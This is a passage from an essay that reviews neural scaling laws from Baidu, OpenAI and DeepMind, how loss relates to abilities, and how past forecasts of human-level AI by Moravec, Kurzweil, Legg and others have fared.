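| Hoffmann and colleagues, first method | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |

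Baidu's exponents are closer to the 2022 result than OpenAI's, but this is partly luck. The Baidu team chose the best network for each dataset regardless of how much compute it took to train, which is the right rule for a team limited by text rather than compute.

With DeepMind's fitted constants, the formula gives a loss of 3.52 for a network with 224 million parameters trained on a billion tokens. If there is no more text, enlarging the network to a billion parameters lowers the loss to 3.28, using about 4.5 times the compute. If there is more text, using the same compute to train the original network on 4.5 billion tokens lowers the loss to 3.09. The best word models that Baidu described in 2019 had about a billion parameters for a billion words, so they resemble the larger network trained on a billion tokens.

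The rule Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave for how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting is directly comparable with Baidu's. A model eight times larger needs about five times the data by their rule and about 21 times by Baidu's. They noted the disagreement without explaining it. Part of the reason may be differences in regularisation, the techniques that discourage a network from memorising its examples. The OpenAI team used dropout throughout, while the Baidu team removed methods that might limit a network's capacity.

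Researchers have since identified several likely causes of the mistake in OpenAI's compute rule. During training, a schedule gradually shrinks the size of each change to the model's parameters, and the loss improves as the changes get smaller. OpenAI's runs all used a schedule lasting about 130 billion tokens. The team measured the loss partway through these runs, when the changes were still large, so short training looked worse than it was. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this helped create the impression that models should grow faster than data. Later researchers, whose work is summarised in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), also blame the small size of OpenAI's test models and its decision to leave some parameters out of the count. Rosenfeld and colleagues had warned that they had shown their own law only for fixed training settings,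 and the OpenAI result shows how much those settings can matter.

DeepMind tested its rule on a model called Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. The formula explains why Gopher had deviated from the line. Gopher's loss exceeds the constant E by 0.30, with 0.25 coming from the data term and only 0.05 from the size term, so adding parameters could lower the loss very little.

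The crossing that Kaplan and colleagues had predicted also mostly disappears if data grows as the square root of compute, because their data law then allows loss to fall as compute to the power of −0.048, almost exactly the rate in their compute law. Their guess about the lowest achievable loss held up better than their reasoning for it. They had suggested that the loss at the crossing, about 1.7, might be the limit set by the unpredictability of language, and DeepMind's fitted constant for that limit was 1.69. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the two groups used different text and divided it into tokens differently, and other groups have since found values up to about 2.

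Chinchilla gave the field a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Companies also pay to run their models, so they often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends. Chinchilla's loss formula predicts that this raises the loss only slightly. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would use the same training compute as Chinchilla and reach a loss of 1.96, against Chinchilla's 1.94, and it would cost about a tenth as much to run.

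Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their curve at the largest budgets, which suggests that the best models may be even smaller than they estimated. But the basic pattern has lasted. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), both the lowest loss and the best model size for ordinary language models followed approximate power laws over the budgets tested.

### The transformer and the slope of the curve

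Baidu's researchers claimed that a better design lowers the learning curve without making it steeper, but they had compared only recurrent language models. The obvious test of this claim is a comparison with transformers.

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, the most common recurrent design, on the same text as their transformers. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but they did worse later in the passage, where a transformer can still use what came much earlier. This suggests that LSTMs benefit less from long texts, though Kaplan and colleagues did not publish a separate exponent for LSTMs.

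Gundlach and colleagues, including Rosenfeld, measured how quickly loss falls with compute in transformers and LSTMs. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same text, then subtracted an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9. The remaining loss scaled as compute to the power of −0.093 for the transformers and −0.067 for the LSTMs, so ten times the compute reduces it by 19% for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM.

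When two designs' scaling curves have different slopes, the advantage of the better design depends on scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. Extrapolation suggests that at 2023 budgets, switching from LSTMs to transformers was equivalent to using about 350 times as much compute, even if the transformers were sized according to OpenAI's mistaken advice.

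The factor of 350 is much less certain than the difference in slopes. The experiment's largest compute budgets were tens of thousands of times smaller than those of 2023, and extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in an exponent. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the improvements they studied combined to give a factor of 3,360. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to about 36,000. They also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so a team that tuned LSTMs more carefully might narrow the gap.

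*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. It fitted statistical models to published results from hundreds of language models and let the exponents change over time. The change was tiny, and a statistical model in which it was the only source of progress predicted new results about as badly as one with no progress. But the method tested for gradual change and might well miss a single jump from one design to another.

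Baidu's claim seems to have held up for most ordinary refinements, though not for the largest change of the period. When Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and reversed four changes introduced since 2017, the exponent moved only from 0.093 to 0.089. Changing the optimizer also made little difference, as Baidu had found in 2017.

The exception undermines the Baidu team's advice to compare designs on small datasets and train only the best one on a large dataset. A design with a steeper curve may have little or no advantage on small datasets, so a team that tests only on those could reject it.

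### Choosing better data

The Baidu team had suggested that filtering the data might improve on the power law. The idea makes sense if learning curves are shallow because most new examples repeat what a network has already learned. A filter that kept only informative examples would let the network learn more from each one.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ben Sorscher and colleagues reported in 2022 that with the right method of choosing examples, error can fall exponentially with the amount of data instead of as a power law. Adding the same number of examples then always removes the same proportion of the error, whereas under a power law a team must multiply its data to get that reduction. The right method is hard to find. Gundlach and colleagues also report that most of the older web datasets in a large comparison were within a factor of three of one another in the compute needed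 to reach the same performance, though a tenfold gain has been claimed for a newer one.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the value of better data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). For each of several years from 2019 to 2025, they collected a public text collection and a published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was worth 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was worth 3.7 times.

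This need not conflict with the large gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer, because Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already used one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* draws on both kinds of evidence and suggests that most measured progress in software may come from better data and from a few changes whose value grows with scale.

A twelvefold saving shifts the curve a lot, but it does not show that better text makes the curve steeper. Patel and Han suspect that the benefit shrinks for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same documents dozens of times. Baidu's suggestion has therefore worked as a way to save compute, but there is still little sign that filtering has broken the power law for large language models.

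### The projections of 2019 beside real models

In February 2019, when GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters made it one of the largest language models, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos wrote that models would easily reach hundreds of billions. GPT-3 did so fifteen months later. Their two language projections can go next to the models that companies built, using the 1.4 tokens per word and 4.3 characters per token that Kaplan and colleagues counted in their web text:

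| Model | Parameters | Training text | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's projected word model | 23.8 billion | 77 billion words, or about 108 billion tokens | 4.5 |
| Baidu's projected character model | 146 billion | 3.4 trillion characters, or about 790 billion tokens | 5.4 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion tokens | 1.1 |
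| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 270 billion tokens | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 20 |

The projected sizes were about right. The projected balance between size and data was also better than that of the large models of 2020 and 2021, whose builders mostly kept the training text near 300 billion tokens as the models grew. It still included much less data relative to model size than Chinchilla's.

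It is harder to tell whether these models reached the projected accuracy. Branwen's figure for GPT-3's loss, 1.73 per token, converts to about 2.4 nats per word and 0.58 bits per character. Baidu's targets were 2.48 and 0.70, so GPT-3 apparently met both. It used about ten times the compute projected for the word model and less than a tenth of the compute projected for the character model. But GPT-3 was given different text and could use much longer passages as context, which makes the next word easier to predict. The comparison therefore shows little more than that the projections were of the right order of magnitude.

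### From loss to abilities

None of these curves shows what a model can do at a given loss. GPT-3 made this obvious, because the most surprising thing about it was few-shot learning. If a user gave it a few dozen solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, the model would usually continue with an answer, without any change to its parameters.

Including solved examples in the prompt helped larger models much more than smaller ones. OpenAI tested this on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage and had also been given to GPT-2. Presenting the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with solved examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by 10, to 86%, compared with a previous record of 68%. Brown and colleagues quote other researchers who had concluded from small gains on the same test that further scaling was "not the path forward".

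Arithmetic improved more abruptly. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and succeeded at every other arithmetic task less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. Fewer than 1% of the three-digit problems appeared in the training text in either of the two forms the team searched for, so memorisation does not explain these results. GPT-3 used about 13 times the compute of the smaller model, which lowers the loss by about 12% on Kaplan's curve, but nobody could have predicted three-digit addition from that drop.

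GPT-3's accuracy on trivia questions rose steadily with model size, but none of the models could spell a word backwards. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes, just as an economy's steady growth does not show which technologies are behind it.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples of sudden jumps in scores as models grew, and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

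A five-token answer that counts only if every token is right illustrates the argument made by Schaeffer and colleagues. A model that gets each token right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% per token the score is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. Per-token accuracy improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement of the GPT-3 models looked much smoother.

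This explains well why some jumps look sudden, but it is less helpful for forecasting. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, so a forecaster still has to predict when the all-or-nothing score will climb. That requires knowing how often the model gets each token of this particular task right, and how that will change as the average loss falls. The curves published from 2017 to 2022 don't show this.

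Chinchilla shows how loosely loss is connected to test scores. By DeepMind's formula, its loss should be only 3% lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It gained 11 points over Gopher on a hard reading test for school pupils but only 3 on LAMBADA, and it did worse in four of the MMLU subjects, including formal logic. Forecasters who worked without a curve also underestimated such scores. In 2021, a group of 73 expected the best MMLU score to be about 57% in June 2022 and 63% in June 2023, but Chinchilla passed both figures by March 2022.

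Later work has made task scores somewhat more predictable, though Lourie, Hu and Cho found a smooth trend on fewer than half of the tasks they checked. Patel and Han got usable curves in 2026 by averaging ten tests and repeating each run with different random starting points. Even so, at their largest budget, one newer recipe scored worse than GPT-2's despite having a lower validation loss. They thought noise in the tests might explain the worse score. Forecasting an average over many easy tests is also different from forecasting one useful ability.

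### After text prediction

The curves from Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind all describe pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Companies now add a long stage of reinforcement learning and train models to write out lengthy reasoning before they answer.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025, but that is weak evidence that loss had stopped following the measured curve. The curve predicted only about 11% less loss for ten times the compute, and it did not predict whether users would notice the improvement. The release had seemed to confirm headlines from the previous autumn saying that scaling had stopped working. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, those headlines followed reports that companies were no longer getting enough in return for larger pretraining runs.

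SemiAnalysis argues that the main gains of this period came from training done after pretraining. Its *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's improvements came from reinforcement learning and other post-training. If so, a graph of pretraining loss against pretraining compute would put all of these models at about the same point, although the later ones could do far more.

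Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though such models cost much more to run. Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. On difficult competition mathematics, accuracy has risen roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model writes, so each equal gain in accuracy requires several times as much text.

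Pretraining curves remain useful for planning the model that reinforcement learning starts from, but the best way to divide compute between model size and training text has changed. A model generates a huge number of practice answers during reinforcement learning, which makes a small model more attractive. Patel and Han report that, partly for this reason, companies train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining and can again improve its models by scaling both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

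## How the forecasts of abilities and dates held up

A forecast of machine intelligence takes decades to check, whereas researchers could check a learning curve within months by training the next larger model. Even after decades, people may still disagree about what counts as intelligence. Moravec, Kurzweil, Legg and Cannell each made several claims about how much computing there would be, when machines would match people, which abilities would come first, and how engineers would get there. By December 2026, some of these claims had held up much better than others.

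| | Computing power | Dates | Order of abilities | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Good | Versatile household robots soon after 2010: failed. Human-level robots around 2040: open | Mostly wrong | Right about computing power, wrong about robots and hand-designed modules |
| Kurzweil | Too optimistic by a factor of over 100 | 2029: open | Mostly wrong | Copying the brain from scans played little part |
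| Legg | Reached about two years late | Proto-AGI by 2019: failed. Human-level AI around 2028: open | Partly wrong | Right about learning, wrong that computing power no longer mattered |
| Cannell | Too loose to grade | About 2025, by his later account: failed | None given | The best of the four |

### What $1,000 buys

Moravec's forecasts of computing prices were good. In 1988 he expected a $10 million supercomputer to do 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. He noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. He expected the same speed for $1,000 by 2030. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for video games, passed 11 trillion in 2017 at a list price of $699.

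In 1998 Moravec raised the requirement tenfold, to 100 trillion operations a second, and predicted that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090 came out in 2022 at $1,599, less than $1,000 in 1998 dollars. It does about 165 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks use, and about half that in the more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

A graphics card is only part of a computer, and its operations are simpler than the instructions Moravec counted. In his 1998 paper, he also called for about 100 million megabytes of memory, roughly 4,000 times what the RTX 4090 has. Still, his processing figure is impressively close for a forecast made 24 years ahead.

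Kurzweil's forecast for the price of computing was too optimistic. He expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain, by about 2020. That year Nvidia's RTX 3090, which cost roughly $1,000 in 1999 money, did 36 trillion, about 560 times too few. Even counting 16-bit operations, it was more than 100 times short. Kurzweil had argued that the growth of computing was itself speeding up, so even a large error in his estimate for the brain would hardly matter. The growth did not speed up, and at one doubling every two years, closing the 560-fold gap would take another 18 years.

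Legg forecast that the fastest supercomputer would reach 10^18 operations a second by 2020, and the American machine Frontier did so in 2022. His next figure, 10^20 before 2030, looks out of reach on the standard test, which uses 64-bit arithmetic. But in 2024 Elon Musk's xAI put 100,000 Nvidia chips in one data centre. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, for a total of about 10^20.

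Moravec also theorized that the price of a cheap computer mattered because AI advances at the pace of the machines ordinary researchers own. AlexNet fits this theory very well. *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that a graduate student trained it in 2012 on two $500 graphics cards, in a computer that probably cost about $1,500.

The theory stopped fitting the facts soon afterwards. A machine doing 100 trillion operations a second would need about a century to train GPT-3, and more than 30,000 years for the largest training runs of 2025. Even the factory computer that Moravec imagined in 1998, a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would need over 30 years for one of the 2025 runs. Companies reached this scale by spending $100 million or more on a single run, and Moravec had doubted that anyone would spend that much on AI.

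He made two large errors. He counted the operations needed to run a mind but not the far greater number needed to train one, which made his dates earlier, and he underestimated what people would spend, which made them later. If his dates prove accurate, it will be partly because these errors roughly cancelled.

### Did Moravec predict 2010?

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), the best-known attack on forecasts like Moravec's, gets his date wrong at the start. It is a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000. In it, an imaginary Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010, because supercomputers will by then match the brain's 10 trillion operations a second. Yudkowsky grants in a footnote that Moravec "just about nailed" the hardware, but dates its arrival to 2008, at least four years after the Virginia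 Tech machine.

His objection is that the date of strong AI depends on three things:

1. how much computing power is available;
2. how much researchers know about building minds;
3. how much computing power a mind requires, given what they know.

Moravec had a graph of the first but nothing comparable for the other two, and not knowing either of them is enough to ruin the forecast. Yudkowsky also thinks the brain is a bad guide to the third. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do in sequence with less computation. He compares Moravec's reasoning to an argument from energy use: the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive in the year computers can draw 20 watts.

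Readers replied in the comments that Moravec had never said 2010. One pointed out that he had predicted a brain's worth of computing power for $1,000 in the 2020s, and had treated it as something researchers would need before the real work could start. Another found the probable source of the 2010 date, a sentence about a $10 million supercomputer. Some of Moravec's defenders said the book predicted human-level AI in 2028.

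*Mind Children* contains all of these dates, but for different things. The relevant section is headed "Human Equivalence in 40 Years", which points to 2028. The forecast under that heading covers only hardware. It says supercomputers would match the brain's computing power before 2010, and cheap personal computers would do so by 2030. Moravec then describes the robot that will work beside people "in half a century", or around 2038. He expected it to perceive and move about as well as a person does, and to reason far better. He never says that strong AI will arrive in 2010, and 2028 is a fair reading only if one takes the heading to cover more than hardware.

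Yudkowsky's version would have been closer to the truth ten years earlier. By Moravec's account, he thought in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million microprocessors within about ten years, for a few billion dollars, and that researchers could develop the programs on the machine as it grew. At the end of the 1970s he still thought an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. He stopped tying AI to the biggest machines only when he saw that nobody would pay for one.

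Correcting the date does not answer the argument about the three unknowns. The best reply in the comments was that computing power had grown by many factors of ten, while the number of AI researchers had grown by only a few factors of ten. Computing power is therefore the input that has changed most, so a forecaster should give it the most weight.

Chess gives mixed evidence on whether hardware or software mattered more. According to one commenter's comparison, modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware makes the same computing well over 1,000 times cheaper, which favours hardware. But better hardware could hardly have brought the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015, because old methods gain too little from extra speed.

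Another commenter asked which forecasting method had done better than Moravec's, and thought Moravec's 1988 view was more reasonable than Yudkowsky's ten years later. That seems a fair but limited point. Yudkowsky showed that Moravec had no good grounds for confidence in a date, but not that the date was bad.

### Legg's 2019 and the dates still open

Legg's forecast of a proto-AGI by the end of 2019 is the easiest to grade because he specified that one system would have to learn to see, hear, move, use language and solve simple new problems.

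OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, just in time for Legg's forecast. GPT-2 had learned its abilities from data, and it could do a few things, such as summarising, that nobody had trained it to do. But it could not see, hear or move anything, so it met perhaps half of Legg's description. People who count the forecast as correct are giving Legg credit for how much GPT-2 surprised people.

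The first system that came close to what Legg had forecast was Gato, which his company, DeepMind, announced in May 2022. One network with 1.2 billion parameters played Atari games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It did not process sound, and it usually needed extra training to learn a new task. Even if Gato is generously counted as meeting the forecast, Legg's date was two and a half years too early.

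Legg's main forecast, with an average of 2028, is still open. His claim about what would bring it about is also open but looks weak. In 2009 he thought computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer, yet training compute grew roughly 200 million times between AlexNet in 2012 and the largest runs of 2025, and much of the progress came with that growth. *The Scaling Hypothesis* praises the accuracy of his 2009 predictions and groups him with the believers in computing power, but his post from that year emphasized algorithms.

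In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that by 2029, his own forecast date, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Under the bet's rules, three judges interview the computer and three people for two hours each, and the computer has to fool at least two of the judges. Computers have already passed shorter versions of the test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

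Cannell, who recalls expecting human-level AI by about 2025, has since moved his estimate to around 2030. His account of how it would happen has held up better than the others discussed here. He expected a general learning method, applied to a large enough network with the right data, to learn the separate skills by itself. He also expected the network to need about as many connections as a brain, some 100 trillion, but GPT-3 had less than a five-hundredth of that number.

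The forecast dates that have not yet arrived are now close to what some full-time forecasters expect. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI will begin rapidly improving itself in 2027. That makes Legg and Kurzweil look sensible, but it doesn't confirm their dates, because the group's estimate is also a forecast. Judging their accuracy will also depend on what "human-level" includes. Someone who takes it to mean office work may consider it reached years before someone who takes it to mean every job.

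### Theorems before housework

Moravec expected machines to become intelligent through robotics. In the exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), he proposed building robots from the bottom up, in stages that followed the evolution of the brain. *Robots*, a summary of his timetable, places home robots that can handle objects after 2005 and the first "universal robots", able to run programs for many simple chores, after 2010. The ability to think abstractly as humans do would come last, decades later.

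By December 2026, AI had developed abstract abilities before physical ones. AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades and finishing software projects that would take a skilled programmer days, but nobody could yet buy a robot that reliably tidied an ordinary house. In October 2025, the company 1X started taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid home robot, and planned to have remote human operators guide it through chores it had not learned.

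Kurzweil made the same mistake more boldly, with household robots that were common and reliable by 2019.

Computing power grew about as fast as Moravec forecast, but robots' abilities fell behind his forecast. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he wrote that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like robots possible. The power available to robotics researchers grew from about 1 MIPS to 500 by 1998, and soon passed 1,000. But in 2004, his company Seegrid was building vehicles with about that much power, and Moravec compared them to a guppy.

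Moravec conceded in 1999 that robotics had failed almost completely to live up to earlier predictions. In *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), he warned that computers might soon handle most of people's information needs but still not clean the floors or take out the garbage. That describes 2026 very well, though he was thinking of networked computers, not machines that reason.

He is also the source of Moravec's paradox, which says that computers find adult reasoning easy and a toddler's perception and movement hard. The paradox alone would have been a better guide to the order of events than his timetable. The two conflict less than they seem to, because he expected reasoning programs to advance quickly in narrow areas but to become generally intelligent only once they could draw on a robot's understanding of the world. Language models instead got much of that understanding from text.

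Moravec thinks that progress is roughly following the course he predicted and that the rest will not take long, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a *New York* magazine profile. He agreed to an interview in April 2026, at age 77, after two decades of near silence, and the magazine published the profile in July under the title "Hans Moravec Was Right About AI. Is He Right About the Fate of Humanity?" He spends much of his day talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power and starship designs. His robot vacuum cleaner, after a long line of earlier ones, is the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

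Moravec admits that he was wrong about the mechanism, and he attributes some of his success to luck. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities, with motives programmed by hand. Geoffrey Hinton was developing modern neural networks down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec did not take them seriously. According to Huxiu, he thought they imitated a structure that nobody understood, like a bamboo control tower built in the hope that planes would land. Critics had said much the same about his own belief that enough computing power would bring intelligence.

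Moravec believed in computing power, but he shared the majority view of neural networks. *The Scaling Hypothesis* nevertheless lists him among the "diehard connectionists", the believers in neural networks who foresaw the developments of the 2010s.

The modesty about luck is also fair. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) includes a question, drafted by an OpenAI model, about which part of Moravec's forecast was right and which was right by accident. His forecast of the price of computing belongs in the first group. He also predicted that cheap computing would be used to raise robots through the stages of animal evolution, which did not happen.

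### The forecast nobody made

Branwen writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he had long doubted that scaling would succeed, because the believers' dates "smacked of numerology", and that he knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers where GPT-3's abilities would appear. Both admissions count against the idea that scaling's success was obvious beforehand. According to a note added in December 2020, almost no researcher had been willing, even after GPT-3, to state which abilities a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have.

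The question came up again in a later online discussion about whether GPT-3 had broken with past trends. One participant argued that it had not, because its scores on a standard test of text prediction were about what an extrapolation from 2018 would have predicted. Someone then asked him for a link to anyone who had said in 2018 that a model of GPT-2's size would behave as GPT-2 did, and that one about ten times larger would learn tasks from a few examples. He answered "No" and added, correctly, that this was a much more specific question, though it was also the one people wanted answered.

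Someone else in the discussion used Go to explain what was missing. Go programs' ratings rose fairly steadily for years, while their wins against top professionals stayed at zero and then shot up. A forecaster could have predicted the jump by graphing the programs' ratings, drawing the professionals' rating as a horizontal line, and seeing where the two would cross. For language models, researchers had the rising line, but no one had worked out where to draw the horizontal lines.

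Branwen tried to estimate when a model would predict text as well as a person. He guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, and calculated from OpenAI's formula that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the largest runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, that would happen in 2027. If instead the cost of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months, a run costing around $10 trillion in 2020 would cost about $1 billion in 2038. He called the extrapolation irresponsible. Both dates come from the same curve, but they are 11 years apart because the curve doesn't predict how much anyone will spend.

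### The forecasters nobody remembers

This account includes Moravec, Kurzweil, Legg and Cannell because their forecasts look good now. Such lists leave out many people who were just as confident.

| Who | When | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1964 | A machine far beyond any human mind, more likely than not | 2000 | Failed |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Failed |
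| Marvin Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | 1970 | A machine with an average person's general intelligence | 1978 | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Failed |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Machines that match human intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Shane Legg | 2009 | Roughly human-level AI | 2028 | Open |

Simon and Minsky were among the founders of the field, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing, is famous for the idea that a machine cleverer than its designers could design a still cleverer one. jefftk points out that people rarely cite anything else from his paper. Good also thought that the machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network. He had identified the mechanism Moravec missed, 24 years before *Mind Children*, but his date was badly wrong.

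There is no full count of failed forecasts, but in 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predicted dates did not differ noticeably between experts and amateurs, or between predictions that had already failed and those still open.

With so many forecasts, some will be accurate by chance. If 40 people spread their dates evenly between 1980 and 2060, five of them will be within five years of the right date, whatever it is and whatever their reasons were, and anyone who later looks for accurate forecasters will find those five.

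If machines match people in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right, but so would anyone in 1999 who had followed the habit of predicting strong AI in thirty years. Forecasters always put it about that far away, according to Platt's law, which Yudkowsky mentions in his essay and which is named after the Charles Platt who profiled Moravec in 1995. Vinge's forecast was also for thirty years. Legg's date was about 19 years ahead and Moravec's 40 to 50, so neither followed the habit, though Legg's falls in the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most common.

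A better test is to grade all of a forecaster's predictions. Armstrong organised volunteers to do this for Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. They judged more than half to be plainly false, a much worse result than for his predictions about 2009. Moravec would do badly on robots and well on prices. Legg made few dated forecasts, so his record is hard to judge either way.

### The sceptics' dates

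Sceptics rarely gave dates, as Branwen complained in 2020. Rodney Brooks, who answered Sutton's essay in 2019, was an exception. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. He published his eighth scorecard in January 2026.

His predictions about robots have held up well so far, and on household machines they have clearly been more accurate than Moravec's. He wrote that a robot able to find its way around almost any American home would not appear before 2026 even as a laboratory demonstration, or before 2035 as an affordable product. He also wrote that no robot would be as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Moravec expected mouse-like robots in about 2020 and monkey-like ones in 2030.

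Brooks did less well on language. He predicted that a conversational program that kept track of long-term context and avoided obvious repetition would not appear in the laboratory before 2023 or in public use before 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Brooks could argue that ChatGPT remembered nothing from one conversation to the next until 2024, so this is perhaps a narrow miss.

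He also predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on the next big thing "beyond deep learning". He later counted large language models as fulfilling this prediction, which is generous because they are deep learning on a larger scale. A big thing did arrive, but he was wrong that deep learning was running out and would have to be replaced.

The form of these predictions also helps him. He mostly predicted that something would not happen before a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if progress is fast, and a cautious person can make it safe by choosing a late year. Moravec and Kurzweil mostly predicted that something would happen by a certain year, which fails if progress is slow. Because robotics advanced slowly in this period and language models advanced quickly, each side was bound to get some predictions right.

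Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, made a riskier prediction in May 2022. He offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not reach general intelligence by the end of 2029, and named five tasks it would still be unable to do: follow the plot of a film, reliably answer questions about a novel, work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. He would lose if AI managed three of them. With three years left, AI seems most likely to manage the mathematics and programming tasks and least likely to manage the cooking.
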